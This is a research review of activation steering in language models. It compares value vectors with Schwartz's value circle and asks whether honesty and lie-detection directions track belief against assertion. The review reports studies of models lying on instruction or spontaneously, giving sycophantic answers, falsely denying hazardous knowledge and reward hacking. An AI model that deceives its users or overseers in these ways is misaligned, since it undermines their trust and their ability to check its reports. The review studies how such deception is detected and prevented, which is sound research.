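The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as broad goals that guide people across situations, and his 1992 theory lists ten. Two values are compatible if the same action can serve both, and they conflict if serving one hinders the other. For example, someone who turns down a promotion to look after a parent puts benevolence ahead of achievement. The value circle places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz (2022) describes some conflicts between single values, such as power against universalism, as near-universal.

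The circle of values is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it more or less finely. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19 values and tested their order with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. The results largely supported that order.

Other human data fit Schwartz's circle less well. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering about 251,000 people, and sorted the tables into eight clusters, only three of which fitted the circle well. They also point out that Schwartz never claimed the values were equally spaced, and that the mapping technique used in most earlier studies is biased towards producing circles.

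### Placing twenty vectors on the circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of steering vectors with the circle. It covers 20 values, the 19 above plus objectivity, and uses about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. Nearly all the examples come from a collection of arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values. The question and the value-expressing answer derive from the original argument, and a language model wrote the neutral answer.

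They compared seven steering methods. Four start from the model's activations on the contrasting answers. Of these, contrastive activation addition uses the difference between the activations. Sparse steering uses the same kind of difference between the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The other two rotate the activation or move it along a curved path. The remaining three methods work backwards from the model's output, for example by adjusting a vector until the model gives the desired answer more often. Because the only requirement in these three methods is that the vector changes the answers, it may not match how the model represents the value.

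The comparison with the circle had four steps.

1. For each value, compute the average change that steering makes to the activations at one layer. This gives 20 vectors for each method.
2. Centre the vectors by subtracting the average of all 20 from each one.
3. Calculate the cosine between every two centred vectors, which gives 190 numbers.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these numbers and the ones the circle predicts.

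With 20 equally spaced values, each step around the circle is 18°, so the prediction for two values k steps apart is

predicted cosine = cos(k × 18°)

Caring for people close to you and concern for equality are adjacent, with a predicted cosine of 0.95. Caring and dominance over others are ten steps apart, with a predicted cosine of −1.

Centring matters because vectors for different values are usually similar. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built vectors for four values that come up in discussions of climate change, including social justice and factual accuracy. The cosines between vectors for different values were 0.70 to 0.85, so without centring, every pair of values would look compatible. One shared component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the mean-difference vectors.

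But centring itself creates some opposition. Centring two vectors, such as Xu and Sun's, makes them exact opposites whatever they represent. With 20 vectors of equal length, the effect is much milder, and the average cosine is about −0.05. A negative cosine therefore means only that two values are less alike than usual. The test also covers only the part of each vector that differs from the average, whereas researchers normally steer with the whole vector.

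### How closely the vectors match

The table shows each method's correlation with the circle and how many percentage points steering added to the model's accuracy on the target value. Accuracy is how often the model chose the value-expressing answer over the neutral one. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen was trained further to follow instructions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Accuracy gain, Qwen base | Accuracy gain, Llama |
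|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Sparse steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Output-based: OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Output-based: BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
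| Output-based: COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

All four activation-based methods matched the circle better than the raw activations did, while none of the output-based methods correlated significantly with it. On Qwen, two of the output-based methods were nearly as good as the activation-based methods at steering towards the target value, so a vector can evidently change a model's answers about a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. On Llama, however, three of the activation-based methods also steered more than twice as strongly as the output-based methods.

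A correlation of 0.51 is far from perfect. If two pairs of values were picked at random, the theory and the best set of vectors would agree on which pair is more alike roughly two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. Abootorabi and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a perfect score, because the circle is an idealisation that human questionnaires recover only approximately. This is a reasonable point, especially given Steinmetz and colleagues' results and the assumption of equal spacing. Running the same comparison on human data would show what a good score is.

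The low score for raw activations may also be partly an artefact. Their average cosine was only 0.0009 higher for values in the same family than for values in opposing groups, while the gap for mean differences was 0.39. A gap as small as 0.0009 would be hard to explain if the raw activations had also been centred, so centring them might improve their score.

Larger models matched the circle better. For mean-difference vectors, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested (0.8 and 9 billion parameters), and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The raw activations of the Qwen models improved much less. Comparisons between families are less reliable. Mean-difference vectors on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in the comparison of methods but 0.37 in the comparison of models, so a gap of 0.1 between two families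 may not reflect a real difference.

Every activation-based method did worse after instruction tuning, but the comparison covers only one model, Qwen3.5. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that such effects depend on the model family. The study built mean-difference vectors for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and measured how well they separated moral from non-moral Reddit posts. The vectors separated the posts in all seven base models. Further training weakened the separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B, but strengthened it for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B. Separation measures how strongly a model represents each concern, not how the concerns relate to one another, but these results suggest that the drop in Qwen3.5 may not be typical.

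### Steering one value and measuring the other 19

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether the arrangement affects behaviour by steering towards each of the 20 values in turn and measuring the change in accuracy on the other 19. The results form a table of 380 entries, one for each combination of a value steered towards and a different value tested.

Some vectors raise accuracy on almost everything, which makes a whole row high. Some values are easy to raise with any vector, which makes a whole column high. Neither effect says anything about the relation between two particular values, so the researchers subtracted the row and column averages. Suppose the columns have equal averages, and steering towards caring raises accuracy by 12 points on concern for equality, by 4 on dominance and by 8 on average. The remainders are then +4 for equality and −4 for dominance. The main transfer score weights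 each remainder by the predicted cosine:

transfer score = (1/380) × Σ remainder(a, b) × cos(18° × steps from a to b)

The score is high if steering helps nearby values more than average and distant values less. A second score measures only whether transfer is greatest within a family of values, smaller across families and smallest between opposing groups, regardless of the size of the effects.

The activation-based methods did well on both scores, while the output-based methods stayed near zero. A third measure, which tests only whether average transfer falls as the distance between values grows, showed the same split. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady decline. Activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama, while output-based methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

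Abootorabi and colleagues then tested whether a method's match with the circle predicts transfer better than its accuracy on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, the match had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the main transfer score, compared with 0.78 for accuracy. On the second score, the gap was 0.18. With only 14 data points, the 0.06 gap on the main score could easily be chance, since a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.95. On Llama, the methods that matched the circle best also steered most strongly, which makes it harder to tell whether the match or the strength explains the transfer.

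The paper also concludes that steering towards a value suppresses opposing values, but the transfer scores cannot show this. In the example above, dominance has a remainder of −4 even though accuracy on it rose by 4 points. A vector might slightly raise accuracy on all 20 values, perhaps because it favours the human-written answers over the model-written ones, and the subtraction would hide this. Han and colleagues' text adventures, where the power and benevolence vectors had opposite effects, are better evidence of opposition between values.

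Pan and colleagues measured how steering toward one value affected others, without subtracting averages. A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and chose the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. With ordinary mean-difference vectors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the steered answer won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other three. The other values did not rise on average, despite the heavy overlap between the vectors. Uncentred cosines therefore predicted behaviour poorly in this experiment, though the steering was also weak.

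### Labels, wording and chance

Many of the arguments in Abootorabi and colleagues' dataset express more than one value. An argument for free school meals might count as both caring and concern for equality. If neighbouring values share arguments more often than distant ones, their vectors will look alike even if the model represents the values quite separately. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of equal length, a and b, and half the examples of each value also express the other. The two mean-difference vectors are then

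a + ½b and b + ½a

and their cosine is 0.8. If only a quarter of the examples overlap, the cosine is still 0.47.

To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt the vectors, using single-label examples wherever they could. Some values had too few, so only about half of the new set was single-label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse steering and from 0.46 to 0.32 for mean differences, while the output-based methods stayed below 0.08. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the different mix of examples, because the score for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But shared labels would make raw activations look alike too, so they could explain both falls. The activation-based methods still did better than the others, but the remaining examples with several labels may account for some of their correlation.

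Wording is a less likely explanation. After the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, sparse steering scored 0.44 and mean differences scored 0.46. A second sample that shared no examples with the first gave 0.45 and 0.44, respectively. But paraphrasing keeps the topic and the value labels, so it cannot rule out that neighbouring values come up in arguments about similar things.

A more direct control would test whether the vectors fit Schwartz's order better than they fit the pattern of shared labels. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) made a similar comparison for programs that detect values in text. Schwartz's order made the predicted sets of values more coherent than a random order or the observed pattern of shared labels did, although accuracy hardly changed. The improvement was small, about 0.015 on the paper's measure of incoherence, but it shows that Schwartz's order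 can contain information that shared labels do not.

The reported significance levels also need some caution. For sparse steering, the paper gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, which treats the 190 pairs as independent even though each value appears in 19 of them. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 values many times and count how often a random order fits as well as the real one. The main result would probably survive this test. The circle predicts the same set of cosines for every value, so one unusual vector that resembles all the others could not produce a good fit by itself. But the test is easy to pass, and vectors that encoded only topics would probably pass it too.

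Abootorabi and colleagues also tried Moral Foundations Theory, which puts care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. Using 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts, they compared the average cosine within groups with the average between groups. For mean-difference vectors, the within-group average was higher by 0.097 on Qwen and 0.104 on Llama. The gap was under 0.002 for raw activations and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the output-based methods. This makes it less likely that the result depends on Schwartz's theory, but it tests only one division into two groups, and they accept that it is not a full test of the arrangement.

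### Causal graphs of values

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show that changing one value affects another but not the reverse. One-way effects do seem to occur. Ong and colleagues found one with thoroughness and uncertainty, and in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), conformity tended to dominate hedonism when the researchers steered towards both.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, represented relations among values as arrows of influence instead of distances. They gave two instruction-tuned models questionnaires on 17 values while the models played 100 invented characters, each with a name, job and personality type. They repeated this while strongly amplifying each of 25 sparse-autoencoder features. They then applied a standard algorithm to about 2,500 sets of answers to infer which values seemed to influence which others. For comparison,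 they had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense.

If a graph is right, changing a value should also change the values its arrows lead to, but no others. The researchers tested this on new characters and new questions. For each graph, the table shows how often the values that should have changed did, and how often the others changed.

| Model and way of steering | Model's graph: expected | Model's graph: others | GPT-4o's graph: expected | GPT-4o's graph: others |
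|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, characters | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma-2B, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B, characters | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama3-8B, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graphs learned from the models' own answers were useful but imprecise, since around half of the values that should not have changed did. With GPT-4o's graph, the values that should have changed did so less often than the others in all four cases. Kang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are organised differently from human ones. But GPT-4o's graph is a guess about human values rather than a measurement, and the 17 values include items such as anxiety disorder that are not on Schwartz's circle. The algorithm can also show one value influencing another when both share a common cause, such as a character's general agreeableness, which affects many answers at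 once.

The learned graphs can still help a researcher anticipate side effects, but they do not show whether a side effect will be welcome, because the test counts any change, up or down. These results do not contradict those of Abootorabi and colleagues, who mostly studied base models and found only a partial match with the circle.

### What a circle leaves out

Closeness on a circle is a matter of degree, as it is on the map of mammals that Rumelhart and Abrahamson used. A set of vectors could reproduce the whole circle while recording only how similar the values are to one another, which is consistent with the sceptical view. The result does count against a cruder version of that view, that each vector contains only the format of its examples, because all 20 sets of examples had the same format.

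Two values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle can differ in how much the relationship between the person acting and the person who benefits matters. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people close to the person acting, and universalism concerns the welfare of everyone. Suppose a manager asks whether to hire a struggling friend or a better-qualified stranger. Steering towards benevolence should favour the friend, and steering towards universalism should favour the stranger. To answer correctly, the model has to work out who is close to whom. A vector that only made answers more concerned with other people's welfare would fit the circle well but would not help the model choose between the candidates.

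Existing tests mostly leave such cases out. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, but the two values always come from different regions of the circle. This excludes conflicts between benevolence and universalism, which share a region. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also assume that steering towards a value moves answers towards its neighbours and away from its opposites. They found it harder to match answers to users who put power or achievement first than to users who put caring first. Distance on the circle does not explain this difference, which perhaps arises because models already tend to give caring answers. Abootorabi and colleagues' transfer scores would not show a general difference of this kind, because removing the row and column averages also removes it.

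## Whether an honesty direction tracks the relation between belief and assertion

Vectors can match Schwartz's circle by recording only how similar the values are. Honesty is a stricter test, because a statement is honest only if it matches what the speaker believes. Researchers have found many directions that separate honest answers from dishonest ones, but a lie usually differs from an honest answer in several ways. It is false, it is not what the user expects, it may use evasive words, and the model often tells it while playing a dishonest character. A direction could track any of these instead of the match between belief and assertion. For each alternative, the table gives a case that would distinguish it from that match.

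| Property the direction might track | Test case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Factual truth | The model asserts something false that it believes | Honest |
| What the user expects to hear | The model gives up its own answer and repeats the user's | Dishonest |
| Deceptive wording | The model says "I don't know" once when it knows the answer and once when it doesn't | Dishonest, then honest |
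| A persona | The model plays a swindler who answers one question truthfully | Honest |

All these tests depend on knowing what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure with the beliefs it states otherwise. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) points out that belief is harder to establish in models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. The paper surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence of the beliefs they were supposed to contradict.

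### Early truth directions

Much of the early work looked for truth rather than honesty. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe inference-time intervention, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head and steered the outputs of the heads whose probes did best. Mean-difference vectors steered better than the probes' directions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found the same with true and false statements, and warned that a probe might pick up features that merely accompany truth in its training data. Andy Zou and colleagues came closer to honesty in 2023 with representation engineering, which paired the same statement with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive.

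Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements combines the two, and on negated statements their contributions oppose each other.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

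In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects others. They used true and false versions of five kinds of claim: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether some action is wrong). They also built two sets of unusual lies.

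To study sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed. They then repeated the questions, adding the biography of an invented expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model therefore agreed with the expert in both the honest and the dishonest cases, so agreement alone could not reveal the lies.

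For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies.

They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest statement. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the probe tends to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of claim (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example) and to some existing tests of deception, such as concealed insider trading. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies,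 and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary claims. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for it.

The labels matter for interpreting these scores, because the three kinds of lie have little in common.

| What counts as a lie | Is it true? | Does it match the model's belief? | Does it fit the user's expectation? |
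|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim after "Please tell me a fact" | No | Presumably not | No |
| Switching to the expert's answer | Usually not | No | Yes |
| A true claim while pretending to be dishonest | Yes | Presumably | No |

The last case is not a lie if honesty is defined as a match between belief and assertion. A direction that tracked either this match or truth should score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted set, and one that tracked the user's expectation should score close to 1. The actual score of about 0.55 fits none of the three. None of these properties has the same value in all three rows, so none can explain by itself why the combined probe succeeds everywhere. That probe must use a mixture of cues, or some other property that nobody has yet identified.

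The failure on sycophantic lies is more damaging, because the labels there match both truth and belief. Part of it may come from the format, since the reply gives only an option letter and the content is elsewhere. But format doesn't explain all of it, because probes trained on four of the kinds of claim scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 after chat training. Ying and colleagues conclude that this training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen models, they saw the same shift only when they trained the probes with a different setting.

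### Why similar probes can look unrelated

The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect). Ying and colleagues did far better with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probes w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

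This predicted transfer almost perfectly, with R² = 0.98.

A two-dimensional example shows why the weighting matters. Let the probes be (1, 10) and (1, −10), and let the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because the second axis hardly affects either probe's scores.

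The formula is also just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test dataset classifies it almost perfectly, its scores are close to the true labels, and any other probe whose scores correlate with them must do well too. This makes the near-perfect prediction less surprising. The formula also requires a good probe for the new kind of lie, so researchers cannot use it to anticipate failures on lies that nobody has collected.

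### The same denial from a model that knows and one that doesn't

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined lies about knowledge. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 are such denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the activations, detects lies in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.916.

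They first built persona directions. The model played deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest roles, such as a fact checker, and each direction was the mean-difference vector between the two groups. The direction built from the most roles averaged 0.899 over five datasets and scored 0.912 on the lies about knowledge. A narrower direction, built from roles that feign ignorance and their honest counterparts, detected denials, which can produce such a score. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

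Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They also built a knowledge direction, which uses no lies by the model:

1. Take 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places.
2. Write the same two denials into the model's reply after every question.
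3. Compute the mean-difference vector at the words of the denials, with the answerable questions as the positive examples.

For each model, the table gives the AUROC on identical replies for the best of the three main persona directions. With so few examples, some random directions also score well, so the last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
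|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona directions mostly lose their advantage once the wording is fixed. The knowledge direction keeps a modest advantage in three models, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. But the lies and the honest denials are answers to different questions, so the direction may detect a difference between the questions instead of the model's knowledge. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well on Llama (0.779).

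Knowing an answer also differs from lying about it, since a model that knows the capital of France has the same knowledge whether it says "Paris" or lies. On lies that Gemma told under instruction, the knowledge direction scored 0.277, ranking honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

### The same answer in two situations

Bajwa and Poesio's deception test has 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. The two versions have the same question and answer and differ only in the system prompt. For example, "I never touched the vase" is honest if the assistant left the vase alone, but a lie if the assistant broke it. The probes used only the activations at the words of the answer.

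Both versions of the answer contain the same tokens in the same order, so a method that used only the answer's text would give them the same score. Any difference in the activations has to come from the system prompt.

Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the best, which used a mean-difference vector, scored 0.992. This is good evidence that the activations at an answer contain information beyond the answer itself. However, the probes may have responded to cues in the system prompt rather than to a mismatch between belief and assertion. In the training pairs, the prompt described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and the same true statement followed, cut off five words before its end. The assistant had not yet asserted anything false, so the probes may have learned to recognise a deceptive role or intention. The deceptive scenarios in the test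 also give the assistant something to hide, and a probe could respond to that regardless of what the assistant says.

The best probe scored only 0.706 on 371 other scenarios, in which the situation stayed the same but the answers differed. This would be expected if the probes mostly track the situation. However, Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.964 on these scenarios, so model size may also matter.

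### Crossing belief with assertion

A better test would vary both the model's belief and its assertion. For example, a model might believe that a shop closes at five or believe that it closes at six, and it could say either time in each case.

| | Says "five" | Says "six" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes five | Honest | Lie |
| Believes six | Lie | Honest |

If a direction's score is the sum of a contribution from the belief and a contribution from the assertion, it cannot score both lies above both honest answers. The two honest cells together contain each belief and each assertion once, and so do the two lies, so both pairs have the same total score. A direction can score both lies higher only if the model has already compared belief with assertion and stored the result, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours".

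The tests with identical replies cover only one column of this table. Within that column, a cue for the belief or the situation is enough to tell honest replies from dishonest ones, so these tests cannot show whether a combined detector tracks the relation between belief and assertion. Al Zami and colleagues add their persona and knowledge directions, and the sum can detect when a model knows an answer and denies it. If the two directions track only denial and knowledge, the sum cannot also detect when a model claims knowledge it lacks without flagging some honest replies.

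Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data come closer to a full test because the model's original and final answers both vary among the options. A probe trained on these data scored above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind, so the model seems to store some comparison. But that comparison might be between the model's belief and the user's answer, which also differ only when the model lies.

Separating these requires honest replies to mistaken users. Bajwa and Poesio's separate sycophancy dataset includes such replies. It also includes honest agreement, which makes up 29% of the honest training replies. With that mix, a detector that recognised only agreement would score 0.855. Their best probe scored 0.976 on the domains it was trained on and 0.879 on arithmetic. The first score suggests that the probe detects more than agreement, but the second is barely above what agreement alone could achieve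 if the arithmetic data has a similar mix. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

### Detecting a lie and preventing one

A probe that tracked the relation perfectly might still be useless for steering. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank examples almost identically, but adding one to an activation moves it in nearly the opposite direction from adding the other. Both move it mostly along an axis on which ordinary activations hardly vary. Large weights on that axis therefore have little effect on classification, but steering with them takes the activation far outside its usual range.

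*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied a related problem, models inventing facts about things that don't exist. One direction perfectly identified the names of nonexistent things, but steering along it made fabrication worse. A second direction made the model decline to answer but was a poor detector, and its cosine with the first was only 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Rotating the first direction 15° towards the second raised refusals from 13% to 60% on one part of a held-out test.

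The best place to detect deception can also differ from the best place to find a steering vector. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously because the scenario gave it a motive. The vectors that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for the spontaneous lies did little better than guessing, with 53% accuracy. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 over the words of the reply, where detection worked well.

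| Deception score, 0 to 100 | No steering | Minus the instructed direction | Minus the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

Both directions reduced both kinds of deception, so their effects overlap. Spontaneous fabrication was rare. Subtracting the instructed direction corrected 97% of the scenarios in which it occurred, and subtracting the spontaneous direction corrected 86%. Random directions corrected 35%, so a study without that control would have overstated the effect.

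The importance of the tokens just before the reply fits an earlier result. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie and disabled its components one at a time. Around layers 10 to 12, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, the model combined the subject of the question with the instruction to lie. It then used the result at the last token, around layer 13. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. A vector added near those tokens could make the model more honest by weakening the instruction to lie, without any comparison between the model's answer and its belief.

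Bajwa and Poesio found that steering could change how a model judged deception with little change in how much it deceived. In the role-play scenarios, their mean-difference vector made the model more likely to call a transcript deceptive, by a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. But a judge scored the model's own replies as hardly more deceptive. The study tried only to induce deception, with 24 replies per setting, so it provides little evidence about whether steering can make a lying model honest. Al Zami and colleagues did change behaviour by adding a persona direction, which reduced how often the model disclosed an awkward fact from 48% to 20%. However, the steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters.

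### Steering towards honesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) reports the strongest results. In its training scenarios, the system prompt describes a mistake the model made, such as missing a security flaw, and ends with an instruction either to report it truthfully or to deflect. An affected user then asks about the mistake. The honesty direction comes from a classifier trained on 50 such scenarios and closely matches the mean-difference vector.

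They compared adding a fixed vector with two methods that choose the amount for each token. Let ρ be how far an activation h lies along the honesty direction v (of length 1), and m the boundary between dishonest and honest examples. If ρ is below m, the target method moves the activation to a fixed point s among the honest examples, and the mirror method reflects it across the boundary:

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

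mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Activations already above the boundary stay unchanged. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first two columns use a judge's honesty score from 0 to 100, measured while a prompt tells the model to be dishonest. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Honesty, steering prompt and reply | Honesty, steering reply only | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
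|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 38 | 77.1% | About 69% |
| Target | 77 | 42 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The effect on lying is large and carries over to quite different settings. In a game where two impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The same direction also increased honesty in a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its MASK honesty rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, well above the 56% measured before fine-tuning. Its rate of misaligned answers, which was zero before fine-tuning, fell only from 41% to between 21% and 24%. The direction therefore seems to affect honesty more than good behaviour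 in general.

Two results count against the idea that the honesty direction tracks a mismatch between belief and assertion. First, most of the gain disappears when only the reply is steered. This suggests that much of the effect comes from weakening the dishonest instruction as the model processes it, as Herbster and colleagues also suspect. Second, on Llama, activations from ordinary exam questions and requests fall near or below the honesty boundary, even though they involve no lying. The target method therefore steers them too, which lowers accuracy by 16 points.

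A direction from "report truthfully" to "deflect" might also track disclosure. Many of the tests reward a model for revealing something. In one, an investigator uncovered hidden behaviours in 83–91% of cases with steering, compared with 42–44% without it. The improvement on MASK is harder to explain this way, because some of its scenarios press a model to deny well-known facts. Asking a model about a mistake it didn't make would distinguish honesty from disclosure, because a model steered towards honesty should still deny the mistake, while one steered towards disclosure might confess to it.

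Effects on refusal are harder to judge, because a model can stop lying by declining to answer, and a measure that counts only lies would score that as a success. Huan and colleagues note that models may refuse or produce gibberish when researchers control their activations, and the liar score used in their study is lower for gibberish than for a clear lie. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) avoids part of the problem by recording the rates of lies and honest answers separately. It steers away from reward hacking (gaming the measure by which a model is scored). At the strongest setting, lies became rarer in four of six kinds of story, but in stories about a résumé the rate of lies rose from 70% to 90%. With 20 stories per setting, such changes could be due to chance.

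*AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds a check for side effects that other studies could copy. It asks the steered model whether its favourite colour is blue or red, and counts any change in the answer as an error. A vector that changes such answers does more than correct lies about important matters.

### One relation or a mixture of cues

A probe can detect every kind of lie it was trained on without having found one relation common to them all. Suppose lies of one kind carry cue x and lies of another kind carry an unrelated cue y. A probe that adds x and y will detect both kinds but fail on a third kind that carries neither cue.

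Ying and colleagues' experiments suggest a mixture of general and more specific truth directions. They removed from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then trained new probes. These still worked perfectly on the kinds they were trained on, and they transferred to some of the others but not all. If all kinds of truth depended on one shared direction, removing it should have damaged every probe. They also found at least five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked fairly well on all the datasets, so there is no single general truth direction.

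They then steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one (by 0.05 on average), while the general direction slightly lowered it (by 0.07). The paper suggests that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. The test has limited bearing on honesty because nothing in the questions gave the model a reason to lie, so an honesty direction had little to correct.

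A more direct test is to try a detector on lies left out of its training. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of six datasets and tested them on the sixth. The average score was 0.850, or 0.915 without the lies about knowledge, which shows good transfer among fairly similar lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained whole models to detect lies, which allows for much more complicated patterns than a single direction. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been asked to spot lies. A shared cue for lying may still exist, but training did not reliably find it.

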